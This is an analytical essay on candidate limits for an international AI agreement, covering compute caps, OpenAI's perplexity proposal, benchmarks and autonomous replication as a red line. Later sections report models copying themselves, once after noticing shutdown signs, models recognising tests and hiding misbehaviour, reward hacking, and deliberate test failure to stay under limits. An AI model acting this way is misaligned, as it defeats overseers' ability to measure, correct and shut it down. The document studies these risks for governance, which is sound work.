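Two compute thresholds have an advantage as focal points because legislators have already adopted them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may also argue that the model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold.

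American law uses a figure ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California adopted 10^26 in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure from January 2027. Both state laws require developers above this threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

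These laws might give negotiators an anchor, as an earlier treaty would. Officials and company lawyers already know the two numbers, and companies already keep the records. But each law only requires paperwork above its number, and a developer who has done the paperwork may train a model of any size. A proposal to ban all training above 10^25 would require Europe to forbid what it now permits under supervision.

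No proposal in the table uses 10^26, but 10^25 appears in the EU's law, in the pause-button paper, and in the plans of Aguirre and Miotti, usually as the point where oversight starts. If any figure is becoming focal, it is 10^25 as a line for licensing or monitoring. For a ban, the precedents vary too much to favour any number. China set neither of the legal figures, and the United States has abandoned the one it briefly used, so both governments would be adopting a number that someone else chose.

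### How fast the cap would have to fall

A 150-kiloton explosion released as much energy in 1990 as it had in 1974, so the test-ban limit kept its meaning without anyone touching it. A cap on compute loses its meaning as methods improve. If developers need g times less compute each year to reach the same capability, a cap that holds capability steady has to follow

cap after t years = starting cap ÷ g^t

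Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3x a year. The middle column shows how the cap would have to fall at that rate, starting from their limit of 10^24. The right-hand column uses 6x, which might be realistic if AI systems took over much of the research.

| Years after signing | Cap at 3x a year (FLOP) | Cap at 6x a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
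| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| Cap reaches 10^22 | After 4.2 years | After 2.6 years |

A cap lowered to 10^22 FLOP would restrict small companies and university departments, because a run of that size takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. If the parties instead left the cap at 10^24 FLOP and training efficiency improved 3x per year, then after three years a developer could legally train a model as capable as one that took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the time of signing.

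The 3x comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, whose *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is 2.8x a year. Going from 10^24 to 10^22 takes 6.6 halvings, or 2.8 years at the fast end of the interval and nearly eight years at the slow end. A treaty that fixed the schedule in advance could therefore be wrong by roughly a factor of two in either direction.

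The estimate may not hold under a cap. It may be too low, because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text and left out improvements in post-training, which have been large since 2023. On the other hand, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that much of the historical gain came from methods that help large models more than small ones, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. They concluded that progress for small models had been much slower than people assumed. Under a low cap all new models would be small, so the drift might be slower than 3x. But developers would have far more reason to look for ways to save compute, since that would be the main legal way to get ahead.

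Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given level of performance 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. That would have justified lowering a cap of 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 at once, but the other party would have had to believe that the gain was as large as the discoverers said.

Scher and colleagues would try to slow the drift by forbidding research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors would check the code of larger runs against a list of approved techniques. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of. But research ideas are much harder to find than data centres, and in his talk Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

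### What inspectors could count

MIRI's draft would give each country 120 days to list every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, including its location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips. Countries would have to update the list at least every 90 days, keep the chips in declared buildings and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

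Before a run of more than 10^22 FLOP, the developer would hand over the code, access to the training data and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to be physically present and approve the run in writing. Afterwards they could check the declaration by repeating a small part of the work on other chips and comparing the results, since a false declaration would be unlikely to reproduce the numbers recorded during the run. Cameras, power readings and network traffic would provide independent evidence. Al Ramiah and colleagues also describe chips that would count their own operations and attach a running total to the model as it trains, but these need several more years of development. A simpler scheme, in which a chip stops after a fixed amount of work until an authority renews its licence, might be ready within a year but would be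 easier to tamper with.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with this kind of access could make an unapproved run very hard to hide. That seems fair for sites the inspectors know about. For other sites, the difficulty depends on the level of the cap, because a run that breaks a lower cap can fit in a smaller building.

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 in use performs about 10^15 operations per second. The table shows how many chips a cheat would need at that speed to reach each cap in 90 days. The last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten's account of how data centres look from outside.

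| Cap (FLOP) | H100 chips for a 90-day run | Power | What the site looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 130,000 | 130 MW | Difficult to conceal |
| 10^26 | 13,000 | 13 MW | Large cooling plant, odd for a building of its size |
| 10^25 | 1,300 | 1.3 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 10^24 | 130 | 130 kW | Slightly too big for one 12-metre container |

Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100 chips, though the evidence for this is thin. It comes from an image classifier that found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records don't help much with small sites, because a steady load of 100 kW is ordinary among millions of commercial customers.

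So satellites could detect violations of the 10^27 limits fairly well but violations of the 10^24 limits hardly at all, even though the lower limits protect more against dangerous models. Lowering a cap over time also makes it harder to check. If the parties began at 10^26, where a 90-day run still needs a visible building, and lowered the cap to match progress of 3x a year, it would be down to 10^25 in just over two years.

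Sales records can account for more chips than satellite images can. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, however, and Epoch had located the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large sites.

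For small clusters, each country would rely on its own police to make owners register their chips. Scher acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify. If China reported that its citizens had handed in their chips, the United States would have little way of knowing whether they had, and China would have the same problem with American reports. The draft adds protection for whistleblowers and lets either party demand an inspection of a suspicious site in the other's territory.

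### What escapes the count

Post-training is the simplest case, because drafters can include it. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its 10^26 threshold. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 on further training of existing models, since developers have published the parameters of many powerful models and no treaty can recall them. The draft lets people keep using these models but not improve them much. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington treaty, whose limits naval powers could meet by scrapping battleships, as a precedent for a cap below what countries already have. Countries can't do the same with a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

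Compute that a model uses after training is harder to include in a cap. Since late 2024 developers have sold models that work through a problem at length before answering, and these generally do better on hard problems when given more time. A laboratory could train a model just under the cap and then run it on thousands of chips for a month, and none of that computation would count toward the cap. Scher and colleagues name methods that make better use of run-time compute or fine-tuning as a major danger to their agreement, partly because such methods could appear with little warning. A limit on the speed of data centres, like the one Aguirre and Miotti propose, would restrict run-time compute too, but it would also restrict the ordinary work of answering customers.

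A related gap is that developers often use one model to write training material for another, which passes on some of the first model's ability with little training compute. MIRI's draft defines a training run as computation that adjusts a model's parameters, and writing the material doesn't do that. The inspectors would see the material, but the compute used to produce it wouldn't count towards the cap unless the drafters added a rule.

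Al Ramiah and colleagues worry that developers could split a run into pieces that each stay below the limit. Counters on individual chips wouldn't detect this, so inspectors would have to follow the model from one site to the next. Slow connections between sites used to make such splitting impractical, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates. Google DeepMind researchers have since shown that widely separated groups of chips can train a model of comparable quality with about a hundredth of the usual traffic. MIRI's draft would treat chips that work on a job together as one cluster, wherever they are. The rule is sensible, but it would still have to be enforced.

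A government that deliberately hides a data centre is the hardest case. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, though they say this estimate is very uncertain. At the speed assumed above, the larger site would pass 10^27 FLOP in about four months, and the smaller would pass 10^24 FLOP in just over a day.

### Is compute a good stand-in for danger?

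Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that regulators overestimate their ability to predict which abilities appear at which scale. Her evidence includes small recent models that beat much larger older ones, such as Llama 3 8B (2024), which outperforms Falcon 180B (2023) with less than a twentieth as many parameters.

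Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede the point about accuracy. Miotti's treaty calls its thresholds "imperfect proxies". Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and advise against using it alone to determine what a developer must do. The European and American laws use compute in roughly this way. Heim and Koessler's advice is also an argument against a cap, which would make a run illegal on the basis of compute alone.

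A cap can work even if compute predicts danger imprecisely, as long as there is some level below which no model is dangerous. It would also block many harmless models above that level, a real drawback that Scher and colleagues would reduce with exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Hooker's examples of small models overtaking big ones show that the safe level is falling, which is a strong objection to a fixed cap but a weaker one to a cap that the parties keep lowering.

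The more serious difficulty is that nobody currently knows the safe level. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because models trained with slightly more compute had not proved dangerous by 2025, but that is little evidence about the safety of methods not yet developed. They describe their numbers as best guesses. A government deciding whether to exceed a guessed limit by 10% would be in much the same position as Barrett and Dannenberg's players when they didn't know the danger point.

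Al Ramiah and colleagues still prefer a limit on compute to the main alternative, which is to test models for dangerous abilities and forbid those that fail. They argue that tests can find only the dangers somebody thought to test for, and that a model already exists by the time it fails.

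## A limit on a model's measured score

Developers can track some scores during training, which avoids one of Al Ramiah and colleagues' objections to testing. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies base shared limits on one such score, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

### From next-word prediction to a number

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Testers use held-out text, which the developer kept out of training, because a model could reproduce text from its training.

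The loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A model that was certain and right has a loss of 0, and the loss grows as the probability shrinks. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

average loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(average loss)

Suppose a model reads the recipe step "Add salt and pepper" and each word is one token.

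| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| salt | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| and | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| pepper | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Average | | 0.73 |

The perplexity is e^0.73, or about 2.07, so the model's uncertainty was on average about that of a choice between two equally likely words. A better model that gave "Add" a probability of 0.4 would have an average loss of 0.56 and a perplexity of 1.74. Log-perplexity is the same as the average loss, so Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* treats the two terms as synonyms. Since lower scores mean better prediction, a cap on ability would set a minimum allowed score.

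### OpenAI's figures and proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The scores are for base models, which have only been pre-trained, and OpenAI measured them on a held-out snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table lists the levels Pachocki singles out. The middle columns convert these levels, assuming natural logarithms, and the "typical probability" is a geometric mean.

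| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
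| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Further abilities that he can't yet name |

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come from pre-training, and that later training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when a model that scored about 0.76 suddenly began to solve them. Pachocki thinks research on pre-training could speed up just as abruptly, as soon as 2027, and he doubts that methods for monitoring AI will keep pace.

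He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he set no first limit and no date. The window of 0.68 to 0.70 is only his forecast of where new abilities may appear.

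A perplexity limit has two advantages over a cap on compute. Developers measure loss throughout a run and can forecast it from smaller runs, so they can stop before they reach the limit. And if better methods let a developer reach 0.70 with a third of the compute, a floor at 0.70 still stops the run at the same score. Compute is a loose guide to ability. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of those models had advanced the state of the art.

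Two days after Pachocki's essay, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. A developer would take five to six months to go from 0.76 to 0.69 at the newer rate, and more than three years at the older one. The steeper line covers less than a year of models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi, that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI credits most of the acceleration to long-term research and spending on compute, and a smaller part to AI's own contributions.

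On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took the idea further in an OpenAI statement. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and think developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. But they give no number, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they also don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

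A limit relative to people also needs a human score, and OpenAI has published none. People can take a test of this kind, as they did in 1951 when the mathematician Claude Shannon had them guess the successive letters of English text. But models probably became better than any programmer at predicting code years ago, so they would already be past a limit set at human performance.

### Equal scores, unequal abilities

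GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and could do far more, yet their base models scored about the same. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's graph that nearly all the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Pachocki concedes that this kind of reasoning greatly increases ability without lowering perplexity.

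Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pressed the point on 4 December, when he published his own company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an "excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a model will be, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He compared OpenAI's losses with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. His figures appear in another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

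| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity of base model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A floor of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was the stronger model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

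This objection predates the proposal. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws built around the scale of pre-training would miss gains from reasoning at the time of use. He also cited signs that pre-training was "hitting a wall". OpenAI's figures for 2026 suggest that it was not, or not for long, but his warning about reasoning gains still applies.

Pachocki could reply that the base model determines how much later training can achieve. There is some evidence for this. 机器之心 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model with both a much lower loss and a much higher index score than Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. But the reply works only if the ceiling for a given base model is fairly low, and GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points with nearly the same loss. Developers held at a perplexity limit would also work harder to raise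 that ceiling.

Kaplan worries that this effort would go into reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase the reward itself or pursue goals its developers never intended. On Anthropic's automated tests for misbehaviour, its small Haiku 5.5 model scored 3.19 and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. Larger models are also better at recognising a test, so their scores may understate how much they misbehave. Even so, a limit on pre-training alone could steer developers towards the riskier stage. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including how much AI speeds up research. OpenAI's leaders also want other measurements alongside perplexity, so the disagreement is partly about which measure should come first.

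According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers said that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. A model trained to predict what people write improves its score by predicting their mistakes too.

### What the score depends on

Two perplexity scores are comparable only if the testers used the same text and split it into tokens the same way, as Mint's *What is perplexity metric* explains. Pachocki lists the difficulty of comparing laboratories as a weakness of his proposal. OpenAI's test measures how well a model predicts the company's own code, and he admits that, because of what OpenAI trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 on, their skill at predicting code is a poor guide to their general ability.

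The choice of text would matter more between governments. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed on a floor of 0.70, measured on American code. A Chinese model as capable as an American model that scores 0.70 might score 0.74 because it was trained on different material, and it could legally go on improving. Each government would therefore want test text that its own models find unfamiliar. Limiting nuclear tests by seismic magnitude had the same flaw. A mixture of texts from both countries would reduce the bias, but they would still have to bargain over the mixture.

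A smaller problem, which has a technical fix, is that loss per token depends on how the text is split into tokens. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 80 on 400 bytes of text. If one developer's software splits the text into 100 tokens and the other's splits it into 80 longer ones, the first model scores 0.80 and the second scores a worse 1.00, though both predicted the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes (and by ln 2, to convert to bits) gives 0.29 bits per byte for both. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its graph for a change of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer and OpenAI made no correction, the graph understates progress in the years when it looks flat.

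Microsoft has shown that two companies can compare scores if they cooperate. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI work, reported that its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission and used the same tokens. Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested bits per byte and other test texts for wider use. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic and OpenAI can for now compare only the shapes of their loss curves, because each uses its own data and units.

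The lowest possible score is also unknown. No model can predict text perfectly, because writers make choices that nothing earlier in the text determines. Pachocki expects that as models approach this minimum, smaller improvements in score will bring larger gains in intelligence. If the minimum for OpenAI's code were 0.60, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (0.99 to 0.91) would have closed 21% of the gap to the minimum, and a step from 0.70 to 0.68 would close 20% of the remaining gap. If the minimum were 0.40, those figures would be 14% and 7%. Negotiators could not tell from the scores whether crossing Pachocki's window was a small advance or one on the scale of GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

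### Checking the figures

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its measurements without both its test text and its base models. An inspector who had both could repeat them with very little computation compared with training. But the inspector would need access to one of a company's most valuable secrets, and satellites cannot detect a model's score as they can a large data centre.

Access would also be uneven. Anyone can score a base model that its developer has released for download. China leads in open models, so American officials could check some Chinese models without asking, but Chinese officials could not do the same with the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic.

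Kaplan expects developers to manipulate the score, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Under a floor, developers would want their models to look worse than they are, and they could easily do this. A developer could have its model hold back a tenth of its probability and spread it evenly over all possible tokens. That multiplies the probability of nearly every correct token by 0.9 and adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the average loss. A model at 0.70 would then score about 0.80, and the developer could undo the change in seconds. Inspectors with access to the code would catch this. They would have more trouble catching a developer who left material resembling the test text out of pre-training and added it afterwards, since that could be an innocent decision about training data.

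### Looking for a point that stands out

Perplexity could itself be a focal point. Developers already track it, and Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a "natural metric" to build limits around. Chinese researchers at the developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University in Beijing reached a similar idea two years before Pachocki's essay. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposed using pre-training loss instead of model size or compute to explain when abilities appear, and found that some appear only below a certain loss.

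Even if the parties agreed on a measure, they would still have to choose a value, and the curve gives them little basis for choosing one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Models improve through a range of values, and there is no visible difference between 0.71 and 0.70 that would lead a rival to treat reaching 0.70 as a different kind of breach. At the pace of 2026, a developer would cross the window from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks.

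A log-perplexity of 0.693 stands out in that window because it corresponds to a perplexity of exactly 2, at which the model is on average as unsure as someone calling a fair coin. People asked to pick a value near 0.7 without conferring might well choose it. But how much it stands out depends on the unit, as with round numbers of FLOP. With tokens that average 3.7 bytes, a perplexity of 2 becomes 0.27 bits per byte, which is not a round number. A different model would also have a perplexity of 2 on a different test text.

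The score of the best existing model might be a stronger candidate, because the parties could adopt "no better than today's" without a theory of the score at which models become dangerous. But they would need a trustworthy score for the best unreleased model as well as the best one on sale.

### Benchmarks and task lengths

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and the score is usually the share that a model completes. Testers run it on the finished model, so the score reflects gains from reinforcement learning and reasoning that perplexity misses. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived, as in the two years before. The perplexity of OpenAI's models barely moved during much of that time, so a government watching only perplexity would have missed the change.

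But a benchmark becomes less useful as models improve. Pachocki says that models had largely saturated the tests of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era by about the time of GPT-4. Once every leading model completes nearly all the tasks, a limit on the score no longer separates a good model from a much better one. The testers then have to write harder tasks, and the parties have to negotiate a limit for the new test.

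Task length looks like a more promising measure for a treaty. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Calendar units such as a week or a month stand out as possible limits. Most people would understand a ban on AI that can do a month's work unaided, and "a month" is easier to agree on as a limit than 0.693.

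METR's tasks do not extend to that point, however. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so it could not reliably tell whether a model had passed even a limit of one 40-hour week. Longer tasks are expensive to build and time. The parties would also have to choose a success rate, since a model that finishes half of its week-long tasks may finish far fewer of them reliably enough for a business. A developer could also stay under a limit on either kind of test by training its model to fail some of the tasks, and inspectors would find it hard to tell deliberate failure from inability.

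## Autonomous replication as the forbidden capability

Autonomous replication is an AI system's ability to copy itself to new computers and keep running there without human help. Scientists from China and the West have jointly proposed forbidding it. Test scores rise gradually, which makes it hard to say where to set a limit, but a copy either exists or doesn't. Of all the candidate targets, autonomous replication therefore looks most like Schelling's difference between "none" and "some", though that line is less clear when someone has to decide what counts as a copy.

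### From a laboratory test to a red line

METR, then called ARC Evals, gave the idea its technical form in 2023. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) studied whether AI agents could "acquire resources, create copies of themselves, and adapt to novel challenges", a set of abilities they called "autonomous replication and adaptation". The agents of the time failed so many simple tasks that the group thought the risk from them was low.

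A researcher in the same group then tried to work out how much ability would be alarming. *Autonomous replication and adaptation* gives a draft definition in which the system starts in an unmonitored data centre with its own parameters, some money and an internet connection. It passes the threshold if it can earn more than it costs to run, pay for further copies with roughly the same starting resources, and become "plausibly resilient to opposition". No laboratory can test whether a system would amass billions of dollars or avoid being shut down, so the definition makes simplifying assumptions, for instance that a system able to make a few copies could also make many. A laboratory test is then possible in theory, but it would be expensive and depend on many tricky judgements, and the researcher admitted that the threshold "lacks legibility and reproducibility". The researcher suggested replacing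 it with a list of specific tasks of about the right difficulty and a rule that no model a developer trains may succeed at more than, say, half of them.

In March 2024 the idea moved from laboratories towards diplomacy, when the Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI held a meeting in Beijing in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) series. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao joined the call for red lines, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The first of the five lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This line covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The other four concern seeking power, helping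 to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out damaging cyberattacks and deceiving regulators.

The scientists wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. Later that year, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that developers give this proof to their own country's authorities.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it. The text itself names no line. Replication appears only in the accompanying questions and answers, as an example of what governments might prohibit: AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers add that they endorse no specific line. (Both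 texts join replication to self-improvement, which is a separate target.)

### Why it looks like a natural place to stop

The rule "No AI may copy itself without permission" is short and absolute, like the limits Schelling expected strangers to converge on. It describes an act, so a leader could explain it without mentioning FLOP or test scores.

The United States and China also have fairly similar reasons to fear autonomous replication. A copy that escaped from a laboratory in California could run on a computer in Shenzhen as easily as on one in Texas, and neither government would control it. AI companies would lose little revenue by giving up such copies, since they earn their money from copies that they start themselves. Military hackers might object, because software that spreads by itself can be useful to them. Even so, the two countries' interests probably differ less here than over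 a ceiling on compute, and the experiments on focal points suggest that small differences in interest matter a great deal.

Red lines also have endorsements from China. The signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* include Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, whereas the announcement of the Statement on Superintelligence named nobody from China. Jakub Pachocki, who proposed limits on perplexity a year later, also signed the call. In Beijing in 2024, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

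Governments have said much less about replication. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety and helped lead the Call, collected what states told the UN Security Council in September 2025. China wanted AI to stay under human control, France wanted humans to decide on the use of lethal force, and the United States rejected "centralized global governance". None of the remarks he quotes mentions replication. The Call's organisers report that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, came up in every workshop they held. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes one of these workshops, which had 76 experts from 16 countries. So there is some convergence on loss of control as a harm to prevent, but much less on replication as the capability to forbid.

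The wording obscures a bigger problem, which is that the ability to copy comes in degrees. Both texts forbid that ability rather than the act of copying, and a training cap would have to do the same, because a model can copy itself only after somebody has trained it.

### Which part counts as crossing

Replication has several parts, and each has an innocent double.

| Part | An innocent act that looks similar | Who might notice it first |
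|---|---|---|
| Copying its own files and starting them | A company moves its model to a new server | The owner of the data centre |
| Obtaining other computers | An office assistant program rents a server for its user | The firm that owns the computers |
| Paying for them | The same program pays the bill from its user's account | A bank or payment company |
| Staying on despite attempts to stop it | A system restarts itself after a power cut | Whoever tried to switch it off |

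If copying a model's files counts as autonomous replication, ordinary practice already breaks the ban, because cloud software starts more copies of a popular model when demand rises and no human approves each one. Drafters would have to exempt copying done under standing permission, and a developer could then give its agents standing permission to do almost anything. If the definition also requires the system to earn the money it needs to run, the ban would miss a copy that runs on stolen computing time. If it requires the system to resist being shut down, nobody can be sure a system has crossed the line until someone has tried to shut it down and failed.

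It is also unclear what counts as a "copy". An agent might save its instructions and memory to a new account while the underlying model stays on its developer's servers. The copy would behave like the original, but the developer could still switch off both.

Epidemiologists separate outbreaks that grow from outbreaks that die out, and the same reasoning gives the nearest thing to a natural dividing line here. Suppose a copy earns e dollars a day, costs c dollars a day to run, survives for T days before somebody stops it, and needs k dollars to set up a successor. If it spends everything it saves on successors, the average number it leaves is

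R = (e − c) × T ÷ k

If a copy earns $60 a day, costs $50 a day to run, lasts 30 days and costs $200 to set up, then R, the number of new copies it can fund, is 1.5. After twelve generations, one copy has become about 130. If the authorities halve a copy's life to 15 days, R falls to 0.75, and a hundred copies dwindle to about three over the same twelve generations.

A value above 1 differs in kind from one below it, because nothing just past 1 halts the growth. But the value depends on the model's surroundings as well as the model. The same system could be above 1 in a country with lax cloud companies and below 1 in a country with strict ones, so no test on a finished model can show which side of 1 it falls on. MIRI's definition of superintelligence has the same flaw, because it depends on how well people can defend themselves.

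A more workable line might be to forbid running any copy for which no identifiable person or company takes responsibility. That would cover such copies on both stolen and rented computers, and it would leave ordinary commercial copies alone. The law of the sea has a similar category, the ship without nationality, which any country's warship may board. The line is fairly bright as a rule about acts, but it gives a government nothing to forbid at the training stage.

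### What the tests found

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested two freely downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. They connected each model to software that let it operate a computer, told it to make a running copy of itself on the same machine, and gave it no further help. They counted a trial as a success only if a separate, working copy was still running at the end. Alibaba's model succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Meta's in 5 of 10. Neither model refused in any trial. In one failed trial, a system shut down its own model by mistake.

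Pan, Dai and colleagues' larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), tested 32 systems ten times each, and 11 copied themselves at least once. One of the 11 used a model with only 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer. Success rose from 10% for that model to 70% for one with 123 billion parameters. No model that scored 39 or below on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, succeeded. Some systems succeeded even when the target machine lacked software or storage. In some cases, a system copied itself without an explicit instruction after coming across signs that people meant to shut it down.

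With only ten trials, five successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%, and a model that fails all ten could still succeed up to a quarter of the time.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models and reported that they could complete few of the key steps. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to method. The companies tested separate skills, while the Fudan team tested the whole process with software that made the model plan several steps ahead. The Fudan team also deliberately used open models, because a system whose model runs on OpenAI's servers cannot make an independent copy without first obtaining the model's parameters. The Fudan systems therefore did not have to complete that step, which is the hardest one for a closed model.

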